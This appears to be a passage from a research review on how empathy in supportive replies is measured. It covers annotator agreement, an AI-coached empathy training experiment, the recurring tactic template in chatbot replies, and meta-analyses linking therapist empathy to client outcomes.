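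For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues could compare annotators' scores with recipients' reports of how the reply made them feel. Crowd workers agreed with recipients better than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11 for experts. This may be partly because crowd workers and recipients both scored generously, as recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7. Weighted kappa falls when one group scores higher overall, even if both groups put the replies in the same order. For example, if two sets of scores correlate at 0.4 and both have a standard deviation of 1.5, their kappa is 0.40 when the averages are equal but only 0.21 when the averages are two points apart. The experts may therefore have ranked the replies about as well as the crowd workers did.

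Even so, 0.11 is very low for people who agreed with each other at around 0.6 on the same questions. An expert judging whether a reply would make someone feel understood is still a proxy rater, and training can make experts consistent without making them good at guessing what a particular stranger felt.

### Visible acts and inferred understanding

| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
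|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Turning to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Would feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
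| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed more on acts with clear markers in the text than on whether a supporter had understood the other person. An annotator can see a question in the text, but must judge whether "Being alone is difficult" shows insight into this person's loneliness or could be said to anyone who is lonely.

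The low figure for interpretations is partly due to one expert. The three pairs of experts had kappas of 0.26, 0.29 and 0.62, so two of them agreed quite well and the third read the question differently. This also explains how Gemini could agree with the experts (0.59) better than they agreed with each other (0.29), because when two of the three experts give the same score, that score is the median.

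Coders can agree much better on interpretations after some training. Sharma and colleagues' freelancers are one example, though their 0.69 is an average over all three mechanisms. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) found a different order of agreement from Kumar and colleagues. An LLM and students trained in the coding scheme scored 50 therapy utterances for each mechanism. They agreed best on interpretations, with an intraclass correlation (read much like a weighted kappa) of 0.75, followed by explorations (0.73) and emotional reactions (0.60). Understanding can therefore be coded, but coders seem to need practice with the scheme first. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their experts skipped the usual rounds of joint practice and call their figures a lower bound.

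Precise definitions also seem to help when training models to detect empathy. *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling* (2025) reports that models transferred better between datasets when the task was to predict specified components of empathy.

### High agreement on questions that overlap

The Perceived Empathy framework had the highest mean agreement between experts, even though most of its questions are about a stranger's feelings, which nobody can see in a text. This doesn't fit the simple rule that visible acts are easier to code. The variance inflation factors mentioned earlier suggest an explanation.

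Eight of the nine questions had a variance inflation factor above 10, the level that Kumar and colleagues treat as high. This means that answers to the other eight questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in each. A single question would have to have a correlation of about 0.95 to predict as much. Using eight questions as predictors with only 50 conversations exaggerates the overlap, but the standard correction lowers 90% only to 88%.

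Suppose a company wants to know whether users return because they felt seen or because they felt accepted, and puts all nine scores into one regression. A variance inflation factor of 10 for "seen" means that the variance of its estimate is ten times what it would be if the questions were unrelated. The company would need about ten times as many conversations for an equally precise estimate.

Only one question had a factor below 10, so the overlap must extend beyond near-synonyms such as "validated" and "affirmed" to at least two of the three questions on emotional support, practical support and effort. The experts seem to have formed one overall opinion of each reply and recorded it eight times. Agreement on that opinion is useful for ranking replies, but a developer can't use it to learn whether a reply failed because it lacked warmth or because it seemed careless, which is the reason for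 having separate questions.

### Coaching people to respond with empathy

In a 2026 experiment, Kumar and colleagues used the six Lend an Ear questions on a much larger scale. Each of the 968 participants had three four-minute conversations with GPT-4o, which played a person in trouble, for a total of 2,904 conversations. One character was Emily, a 52-year-old HR manager who had just lost her job, and another was Dan, a teacher whose father had died the week before. GPT-4o also scored the conversations. The score is the sum of the three desirable behaviours minus the sum of the three undesirable ones, so it runs from −12 to 12. Before any training, participants' scores ranged from −11 to 12.

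After the first conversation, some participants got feedback from an AI coach, also GPT-4o. Others watched two short videos by a human communication coach, some did both, and a control group did neither. The table shows how much each behaviour changed relative to the control group, in standard deviations.

| Behaviour | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
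| Validating emotions | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Turning to oneself | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.22 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Dismissing emotions | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

The overall score rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the coach and 1.26 with both. The videos, which total 90 seconds, reduced advice-giving as much as the coach did. People apparently find it easier to stop doing something than to learn what to do instead.

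A large average effect can occur even when many individuals don't improve. The researchers checked whether each participant had improved by more than the normal variation between conversations. By this test, 21.6% of participants with an AI coach improved, compared with 2.9% of the control group. Coached participants wrote about 200 words per conversation, no more than before, so length can't explain their higher scores.

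One of the participants who improved most began by telling a woman whose mother had cancer, "my mom was diagnosed with cancer last year", and advised her to "take a leave of absence first". Two conversations later, the same participant asked a grieving son about his fondest memory of his father. The second approach follows the framework much better. But the participant's earlier advice came from having travelled 1,500 miles home and stayed for a month, and a real daughter might have been glad to hear it.

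### Felt empathy and expressed empathy

The near-zero relationship between trait empathy and coded behaviour mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. The highest R² was 0.004, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. With 968 participants, the true correlation is unlikely to be above 0.13, which would explain less than 2% of the variation. Scoring errors would weaken the measured correlation, but not enough to hide a strong relationship.

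How far this applies outside the experiment is less certain. One of the two trait measures was a seven-item scale about catching other people's emotions, with items such as feeling pain in one's own leg when a film character is injured. That sensitivity does not necessarily help people find the right words. The other was the single statement "I am an empathetic person", which is broad and flattering to agree with. Participants knew that their partner was an AI playing a part. Most found the troubles realistic, but someone who is deeply moved by a friend's grief may feel little for Dan.

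Participants' views of their own conversations were hardly more accurate. While 74% thought they had encouraged their partner to say more "quite a bit" or "very much", GPT-4o rated only 18% that highly. Self-ratings explained 2.7% of the variation in the scores for this behaviour, compared with less than 0.1% for demonstrating understanding. Both figures are tiny, but the difference fits the experts' results, in that people are slightly better at noticing whether they asked questions than whether they showed understanding.

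### Do other people prefer the higher-scoring conversations?

In a follow-up, 150 untrained people who had not taken part before compared pairs of conversations about the same trouble. They chose the conversation in each pair that would make the person in trouble "feel more heard". Each person made ten choices, for 1,500 in total.

When GPT-4o's scores for the two conversations differed by one point, raters chose the higher-scoring one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten. A ranking of the 150 conversations based on the raters' choices had a correlation of 0.75 with GPT-4o's scores. Ordinary readers therefore recognise something of what the codes measure, at least when the difference is large.

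Kumar and colleagues estimate that the coach's average effect of 2.9 points would lead an observer to prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time. Their fitted model gives slightly lower figures of 58% for conversations about losing a job and 62% on average across the five troubles. The estimate is also indirect, because raters were not asked to compare people's conversations before and after coaching.

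The follow-up can't show which of the six behaviours mattered, because when the team replaced the overall difference with a separate difference for each behaviour, none significantly predicted whether raters would side with GPT-4o. The raters may have been responding to a general impression, as the experts seem to have done with Perceived Empathy. They were also onlookers, so their choices don't show that anybody in trouble felt more heard.

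### One model as partner, coach and judge

GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored the results, using the same framework for coaching and scoring. It told participants to ask permission before giving advice and lowered their scores if they didn't. Some of the improvement was therefore bound to appear if participants followed the coaching.

This arrangement still has some value. A driving instructor and an examiner use the same rules, and a learner who passes has learned something. The value of the result depends on whether the rules are good and the examiner applies them correctly.

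The follow-up with human raters is moderate evidence that the rules are good. But the five characters could not test the rules, because each background story said the person wanted acknowledgement. Emily's friends, for example, annoy her by saying she will soon find another job, when she needs someone to say that it's okay to feel scared. If Emily had wanted names of employers instead, advice would have helped her more, but the framework penalises advice she hasn't asked for.

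The evidence that GPT-4o applied the rules correctly is weaker. To support the accuracy of the separate scores, Kumar and colleagues cite their 2025 study, but its main results are for Gemini. In that study's supplement, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on the Lend an Ear questions was at best 0.70 for encouraging elaboration and 0.39 for demonstrating understanding. For dismissing emotions it was 0.11. Coaching lowered GPT-4o's dismissal scores by 0.43 standard deviations, so something in the conversations changed, but it may not be what the experts call dismissal. Only 5.3% of the coach's sentences mentioned dismissiveness. GPT-4o may have shown a halo effect, giving lower dismissal scores to conversations that had improved in other ways.

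Other results are evidence against the most serious concern, that GPT-4o merely rewards text that resembles its own. When the team had four models act as supporters, GPT-4o gave its own replies the lowest average score, 8.57 out of 12, partly because they contained more advice. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all averaged between 11.2 and 11.6, so close to the maximum that the scale can barely distinguish between these newer models. Participants also rarely copied the coach. Only 1.3% of conversations in the coached group contained one of its recommended phrases in full, though 26% shared a run of three words with one, such as "tell me more".

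The team also measured change without GPT-4o's scores. An algorithm sorted 29,520 of the participants' sentences into 128 themes by similarity of meaning, and three people grouped these into broader categories. After coaching, validation rose by 3 to 4 percentage points and advice fell by 4 to 5. These shifts are in the same direction as the changes in the scores but look smaller. The categories still reflect the team's view of good support. Mentions of prayer, for example, count as "misattuned", though a religious person might find them the most comforting part of a message.

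Human coders could settle much of this by scoring a sample of the conversations without knowing which participants had coaching. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for another set of codes. Two annotators from a professional counselling programme independently coded 60 chatbot replies without seeing the LLM's labels. One code was rare, so the researchers chose replies with both high and low scores for it. A random sample might have contained too few cases to reveal a weakness like the one on dismissal.

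Disagreement between language models can help researchers choose which texts humans should code. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that several LLMs labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the LLMs labelled differently. Human coders' time is best spent on the second group, though choosing texts this way misses any that the models all mislabel in the same way.

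Gueorguieva and colleagues cite the 2025 study as a reason to use an LLM annotator, but note that their task differs because their model marks where each tactic occurs instead of rating a whole reply. They therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 their human coders' definitions and rules and ran it on all 593 replies that people had already coded before using it on almost 3,000 new ones.

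## Ten tactics and a common template in AI replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues coded the tactics in supportive replies to find out why people rate chatbots' replies so highly. In a paper published in April 2026, they argue that language models have learned a template that people like. The six models they tested usually opened by acknowledging the person's situation and feelings, then mixed advice and information with more acknowledgement. Replies written by people were less uniform. The evidence for this difference is good, but the pattern is looser than "template" suggests, and the study doesn't show that the pattern is why raters like the replies.

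### The ten tactics

The team started with behaviours from research on empathy and social support, such as validation and advice. Three coders then revised the list as they worked through real replies, adding tactics they kept finding, such as self-disclosure. The letters in the table are the team's abbreviations for the seven tactics in the template.

| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
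| Emotional expression (X) | Gives their own reaction | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation (V) | Affirms or normalises the person's feelings | "You're not overreacting" |
| Empowerment (E) | Affirms the person's strength or worth | "You are going to get through this" |
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates or interprets the person's situation | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Reappraisal (R) | Suggests another way to see the situation | "That was out of your control" |
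| Information (I) | States a fact or points to a resource | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Self-disclosure | Shares their own experience | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | Offers personal help | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
| Questioning | Asks to learn more | "How are you feeling?" |

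Validation and paraphrasing are easy to confuse because one sentence often contains both. The codebook classifies words that evaluate the person's state as validation and words that describe it as paraphrasing. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. "That's really hard" is validation alone, because it affirms the difficulty without describing it. "You must be terrified" is paraphrasing, because it interprets what the person feels. The distinction is sometimes unclear. For example, the instructions for the automatic annotator classify "That must feel really frustrating" as validation, although it also interprets a feeling.

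The coders dropped four behaviours because they were rare: thanking the person for sharing, religious support such as "Praying for you", terms of endearment, and saying that the writer is currently in the same situation. Human writers sometimes used the first three, so the coding slightly understates the variety in human replies. The effect should be small, since less than 3% of the text in the first study and less than 1% in the second contained none of the ten tactics.

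### Two sets of replies

Study 1, mentioned earlier, compared freelancers with GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The 101 Reddit posts were about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. The 27 freelancers wrote 290 replies, and the models wrote 303.

Three people independently coded 100 of the replies and reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and one of them coded the rest. They agreed less on the order of the tactics. Turning one coder's sequence into another's took an average of 3.68 edits, in sequences about 10.6 tactics long, so roughly a third of a typical sequence depended on who had coded it.

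The empathy ratings reported earlier, 3.71 out of 5 for the hired writers and 4.14 to 4.20 for the models, came from a separate group of 500 people who didn't know who had written each reply.

For Study 2, the team collected 1,000 posts from seven Reddit forums. The human reply to each post was its most upvoted comment of at least 100 words. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 wrote 2,962 replies to the same posts; another 38 are missing because a content filter blocked GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded all 3,962 human and AI replies.

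### What the models used and what they left out

The table shows the percentage of each model's replies that contained three common tactics at least once.

| Tactic | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 95.2 |
| Validation | 90.1 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 94.6 |
| Advice | 96.0 | 89.1 | 99.0 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 81.0 |

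The hired writers were fairly similar to the models on the most common tactics, paraphrasing in 91.0% of their replies and giving advice in 88.6%. The order of the ten tactics by frequency was also nearly the same for writers and models, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They differed mainly in the less common tactics. The hired writers disclosed something about themselves in 17.2% of their replies, which no model in Study 1 did. The models asked questions in only 1% to 11% of replies.

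Self-disclosure appeared in 68.2% of the Reddit comments in Study 2, which makes sense because volunteers often answer posts about things they have been through themselves. The comments contained less paraphrasing, validation and advice than the hired writers' replies. Across the ten tactics, the two human groups' rates of use correlated at only 0.37, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for successive versions of the same model family. Any claim about how models differ from people therefore depends a good deal on which group of people they are compared with.

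Individual human replies used about as many different tactics as AI replies, or fewer. In Study 1, the hired writers averaged 5.5 tactics per reply and the models 5.1 to 5.5. Reddit users averaged 4.3, fewer than any of the models they were compared with. But human replies differed more from one another, as one person might tell a story while another gave blunt advice.

### The template as a pattern of letters

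To study order, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for a common pattern in the replies' letter sequences. They wrote it as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search text. Its shortest version is

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

Its parts work as follows:

- `^` marks the start of the reply
- `X?` allows one emotional expression but doesn't require it
- `[PV]+` requires at least one paraphrase or validation, and allows any mixture of the two
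- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or one statement of empowerment
- `[AIP]+` requires at least one piece of advice, information or paraphrasing, again in any mixture

In the string XPVPAIVQ, where Q stands for a question, X fills the optional first part, PVP fills the second, the third stays empty, and AI fills the last. The match ends there because the next letter, V, is not allowed in the last part.

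The team measured the fit in two ways. Coverage across responses is the share of replies that match the pattern. Coverage within responses is the share of letters in a matching reply that the pattern accounts for (six of eight, or 75%, in the example), averaged over all matching replies.

The two invented replies near the start of the report, to the woman caring for her father, show the contrast. The reply that began "I'm so sorry" has the string XPVA, which the pattern covers completely. The other began with the writer's own mother and fails to match at the first letter, because the pattern does not include self-disclosure.

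Longer versions of the pattern add more sets to the end. The longest is

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

Some replies end before they reach the last set. The team also counted these as matches if a shorter version covered them completely.

| Writer | Replies matching the shortest pattern | Replies matching the longest pattern | Coverage within those replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | |
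| Hired writers | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| **Study 2** | | | |
| Reddit users | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The last column refers to the longest pattern. The team developed the patterns on the replies in Study 1, so the patterns were bound to fit those replies well. Study 2 is the fairer test, and the patterns still matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies there.

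One GPT-4 Turbo reply responds to a person who had written about a rage while gaming that led to self-harm. The reply expresses sympathy, restates the problem and describes the person's passion for the game as understandable. It then lists six strategies, including time limits, deep breathing and professional help, and ends with a reassurance that the person is not alone. The longest pattern covers 80.8% of this reply. The advice is sensible, but the reply contains no question about the self-harm.

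### How strict the pattern is

The longer versions of the pattern add less than they appear to. After the opening, each further tactic has to come from either `[VXER]` or `[AIP]`, which together contain seven of the ten tactics. Those seven can appear in any order without breaking the pattern. Only a question, an offer of help or a self-disclosure can break it. XPVPAIVQ fails the longest pattern because of its final question (Q), and would match completely without it.

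The results fit this reading. Qwen 2.5 rarely asked questions or offered help, and it never disclosed anything. Its match rate fell by only one percentage point between the shortest and the longest pattern, while the hired writers' rate fell by 21 points.

The shortest pattern requires less than "acknowledge the feelings, then give advice". Paraphrasing belongs to both of its required sets, so the string VP is a complete match. The sentence "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" would match by itself, because under the codebook, coders split it into V and P. Llama 3.3 gave advice in 54.6% of its replies and information in 19.6%, so at most 74.2% contained either. Yet 87.9% matched the shortest pattern, so at least 13.7% of its replies matched without any advice or information.

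The pattern also depends on how finely the codebook divides behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, matches its own categories to the ten tactics and groups validation, paraphrasing and empowerment as one. Under its codes, a reply that alternated between paraphrasing and validation would be recorded as a single letter, instead of the many letters recorded by the ten-tactic codebook.

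AI and human replies still differ in how they begin and in what they leave out. In Study 2, between 62% and 88% of the models' replies matched the template's opening, compared with 11.7% of the Reddit comments. Self-disclosure can't account for the whole gap. If 68.2% of the comments contained it and every matching comment came from the other 31.8%, only 37% of that group (11.7 / 31.8) would have matched.

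But people may follow a pattern that the comparison wasn't designed to find. The team built the template around regularities in the models' replies and then tested how well it fitted people. Nobody searched in the same way for a template that suits Reddit users, who have at least one strong habit, telling their own story. A template of a personal story followed by advice might match many of their comments and almost none of the models' replies.

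### Whether the template earns the ratings

In Study 1, the models' replies were better liked and more uniform than the hired writers' replies. They also differed in other ways, such as fluency and evenness of tone, and the researchers didn't vary the tactics while keeping everything else the same. The template may be what raters like, or it may be a by-product of training that accompanies something else they like.

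Study 1's data could help test whether raters like the template itself. About 117 of the 290 human replies matched the longest pattern, and if raters like the template, those replies should have scored higher than the rest. Gueorguieva and colleagues don't report that comparison. A positive result would still leave some doubt, since a writer who paraphrases and validates before advising may also be more skilled in other respects. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take one reply, move its advice to the front or replace a validation with a question, and ask people with the problem it addresses to rate the versions.

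The Reddit comments are weak evidence that support can be popular without the template. Each had more upvotes than any other comment of similar length under its post, and only 6.4% matched the longest pattern. But upvotes come mostly from onlookers, who may be rewarding a joke or a sharp opinion. The team also didn't collect empathy ratings for these comments.

### One model and many people

Study 2 compares each model with up to 1,000 different people, who will look varied as a group even if each person always writes in the same way. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) argues that the output of one AI tool resembles an idiolect, the habitual language of a single person, and criticises studies that compare it with "human language" in general. By this argument, GPT-4o's replies should be compared with one writer's replies to many different posts.

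Study 1 has the data for such a comparison, because each hired writer answered at least ten posts, but the published results combine all 27 writers. Their 40% match rate could arise in very different ways. If 11 of the writers always followed the template and the other 16 never did, about 41% of the replies would match. The rate would be about the same if every writer followed the template in two of every five replies. In the first case, someone whose friend was one of the 11 would find that friend as predictable as a chatbot, while in the second, any friend would offer more variety than a chatbot.

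*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compared the grammar of 12 *New York Times* writers with that of several language models. The human writers differed more from each other than from the models. The study examined grammar, not emotional support, but it suggests that a group of people can easily look more varied than any one of them because its members differ from each other.

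The idiolect argument can't explain why models from three families shared a template, since three people with separate habits usually wouldn't. The models in the news study also differed very little from one another. Someone who switches chatbots for a fresh view may therefore get much the same kind of reply.

### Different instructions, and an imperfect annotator

The hired writers and the models in Study 1 had different instructions. The team told the writers to reply as "a close friend" of the person and to give the best empathetic response they could. It told the models to reply as peer supporters, with an "appropriate and empathic" response of 100 to 150 words. A close friend has more reason to offer a lift or mention a shared experience, so some of the difference in assistance and self-disclosure may come from the assigned role rather than from whether a person or a model wrote the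 reply.

The instructions could also have made the two groups more alike. They suggested that the hired writers start by identifying what the person was feeling, which is close to how the template begins. The team also couldn't rule out that some writers had used AI. If some did, the 40% match rate probably understates how varied people's own replies are.

Each model had one standard prompt and no memory of the user. Gueorguieva and colleagues call their results a baseline and acknowledge that a chatbot with a persona, or one that has learned a user's preferences, might write differently.

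The coding in Study 2 is less certain. Claude's average F1 score was 0.70 in the trial on hand-coded replies mentioned earlier. It did well on assistance (0.91), advice (0.84), self-disclosure (0.83) and questioning (0.81), but poorly on validation (0.59), emotional expression (0.57) and reappraisal (0.45). A separate set of trained models in Zhan and colleagues' study also did worst on reappraisal, with an F1 of 0.59. An annotator can't tell from the sentence "This is temporary" whether it changes how someone sees a problem, because that depends on what the person already believed.

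These errors affect the tactic percentages more than the template. If an annotator mistakes reappraisal for empowerment, both percentages are wrong, but the reply still matches because `[VXER]` accepts either tactic. The three tactics that stop a reply from matching the longest pattern are also among those Claude identified best. The 94.6% figure for validation in Qwen3's replies is therefore less certain than the finding that most of its replies fit the pattern. Errors in the first few letters would affect matching more, because the pattern is strictest there.

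### Wording in other studies and newer chatbots

Gueorguieva and colleagues coded replies from six models, the newest of which was Qwen3. All six are well behind the models available in December 2026. The pattern may not be permanent, since the share of replies matching the shortest pattern fell from 91.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 61.9% for Qwen3, although the posts and the annotator also changed.

Studies of newer models have examined their mix of tactics and their wording, but have not tested for the same sequence of tactics. In *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, people and 16 models wrote the next message in 300 support conversations. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The researchers sorted the messages into 15 strategies, such as reflective listening and reframing. People used the strategies more evenly, with a gap of 60 percentage points between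 the most and least used, compared with 71 to 80 points for the model families. Models relied most on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement.

This supports the finding that people draw on a wider mix, but the difference is moderate. The human figure also combines 12 writers, so it doesn't show how varied any one of them was. In the benchmark's 20 conversations where the person was angry or rejected help, human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations. Several of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model came second in the ranking, though that conflict of interest matters less for the strategy counts than for the ranking.

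In *That Breaks My Heart*, Oliver (2026) read chatbots' wording closely instead of counting tactics. In October 2025, he had 12 invented conversations with each of four chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four reacted to a paper cut with "Oh no" and "Ugh". When he wrote that a wild parakeet his children loved had disappeared, Copilot replied, "That breaks my heart". On another occasion, Gemini told him, "I know how that feels".

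Under the ten-tactic codebook, "That breaks my heart" is an emotional expression, but "I know how that feels" would probably count as self-disclosure, which no model in Study 1 used. Oliver doesn't say how common such claims are, but they show that the 0% figure doesn't apply to all chatbot replies.

How often AI asks questions also seems to depend on the setting. When told about a promotion, ChatGPT asked how the person felt and what the new role was. In the conversations that Zhan and colleagues coded, even older models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns, compared with 42% for people. The very low rates in Study 1 may be partly due to the task, since a writer who can send only one reply can't use the answer to a question.

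Some differences in wording fall outside the ten tactics. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) compared replies to people who had faced verbal harassment, using a program that counts words by category. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' replies scored 77 for positive tone, compared with 26 for laypeople's and 27 for mental health professionals'. The models' cheerful tone is therefore not simply how trained professionals write. An earlier rating study, *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), looked for short runs of words that predicted higher empathy ratings. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, it was the only previous study to analyse wording in this way.

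A single code can also cover remarks that work very differently in conversation. *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication* (Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin, 2023) draws on research into how people talk to each other. Friends tend to paraphrase a story in ways that bring out its emotion, whereas people settling a dispute play the emotion down. Speakers are also careful about claiming to know what someone else feels. A child protection officer told a caller, "you sound as though you're very upset", which shows that the judgement is based on what the officer could hear. "You feel betrayed" is a bolder claim. The codebook counts both as paraphrasing, so two replies coded with the same string of letters can differ in how much they claim to know about someone's feelings.

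### Sameness that a single rating misses

Each rater in Study 1 read four to eight replies, each to a different post, and scored them one at a time. Such a rating can't reflect that the next reply will have the same structure. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern only after several interactions, but they didn't test this.

Automatic measures of similarity can also miss the template, because they mostly compare words and topics. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 42 models answer the same prompts 20 times each. The answers had an average similarity of 0.82, or 0.78 when the researchers reworded the prompt. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, found that every model was more varied than the human comparison texts on the benchmark's own measure of linguistic diversity. These results are compatible with a common template,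 because a model can use different words in every reply and still paraphrase, validate and advise each time.

Zhan and colleagues measured repetition within conversations as "stickiness", the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the writer's next turn. Stickiness was 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 0.27 for people. A standard measure of similarity in meaning was about 0.86 for both the models and people.

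Part of the gap in stickiness comes from how much each turn contains. People used only about two tactics per turn. If a writer picked two of the ten tactics at random each time, any given tactic would have a 20% chance of reappearing, compared with 50% if the writer picked five. The team also compared how often a tactic appeared after turns that had included it and after turns that had not. The previous turn made a large difference for models but little for people, so the amount of content doesn't fully explain the gap. Repetition isn't always a fault, since a user who keeps asking for advice should keep getting it.

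The same team then tried to reduce repetition by training two small Qwen3 models with different rewards. This is the closest any of these studies comes to changing the tactics experimentally. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on the Lend an Ear questions. The table shows the results for the larger Qwen3 model.

| Version of the model | Empathy score | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|
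| Instructions to be empathic, no extra training | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Reward for quality | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Reward for quality and for changing tactics between turns | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Reward for quality and for using many tactics in each turn | 3.49 | 0.86 |

Training for quality alone raised the empathy score but also made the model more repetitive. Adding a reward for changing tactics removed much of the repetition without lowering the score, so a model can score well without repeating itself. Nearly all of the improvement over the untrained version came from the quality reward. When the added reward instead favoured many tactics in the same turn, the model used almost nine of the ten and began to talk about itself, which the scoring penalises.

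No users chatted with the trained models, and each reply followed a human supporter's earlier turns rather than the model's own. The experiment therefore can't show whether the variety would last through a real conversation or whether users would feel better supported.

The evidence from users is thin and mixed. The earlier correlation between repeated tactics and less willingness to use a chatbot again comes from 69 conversations. The same analysis found no significant link between repeated tactics and how engaged users felt or how positive they found the interaction. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025), a study of AI-written messages about stress, participants disagreed about the messages' fixed structure. Some said it made the messages "very easy to understand", while one said it made them easy to "tune out" after a while. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers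 would need to ask the same people again after weeks of use.

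## Counselling and coaching: whether ratings or codes predict outcomes

A supportive reply may not help anyone, even if people like it and coders agree on what it contains. Psychotherapy researchers faced this problem decades before chatbots, because they wanted to know whether a therapist's empathy helps clients get better. They have compared both ratings and codes of empathy with clients' outcomes.

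### Ratings of therapists

In 1957, the psychologist Carl Rogers proposed that therapy works when clients perceive their therapist as empathic, accepting and genuine. Barrett-Lennard turned this idea into a questionnaire, the Relationship Inventory, in which clients rate their therapist. Other researchers collected ratings from trained observers or from the therapists themselves.

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled results from 82 samples with 6,138 clients. The average correlation between therapist empathy and client outcome was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.33. That means empathy accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. To put it another way, if both measures follow a bell curve, the share of clients with an above-median therapist who also have an above-median outcome is

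1/2 + arcsin(0.28) / π = 0.59

or 59%, compared with 41% of clients whose therapist was below the median. This is a modest advantage for any one client, but few things about a therapist predict outcomes better. The correlation generally held across types of therapy and types of problem, though it varied a good deal between studies.

According to the mental health news site Mad in America, clients' own ratings were the best predictor of outcome in the 2018 analysis. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), an earlier edition of that analysis, gives separate correlations for each kind of measure. It covered 59 samples and 3,599 clients, with an overall correlation of 0.31 between empathy and outcome.

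| Measure of empathy (2011 edition) | Correlation with outcome | Sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's rating of their own empathy | 0.20 | 11 |
| Accuracy of the therapist's guesses about the client | 0.08 (not significant) | 5 |

Clients' ratings of empathy predicted outcomes best, but their lead over observers' and therapists' ratings was not statistically significant. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses as showing a significant advantage for patients' ratings, but the 2011 figures support only the ranking.

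The accuracy measure predicted outcomes least well, although it sounds closest to what empathy means. In these studies, therapists usually filled in a questionnaire as they thought the client would, and researchers compared their answers with the client's own. Five sets of results are too few to dismiss accuracy altogether. Guessing someone's answers to a personality test is also quite different from following what they are trying to say in a session.

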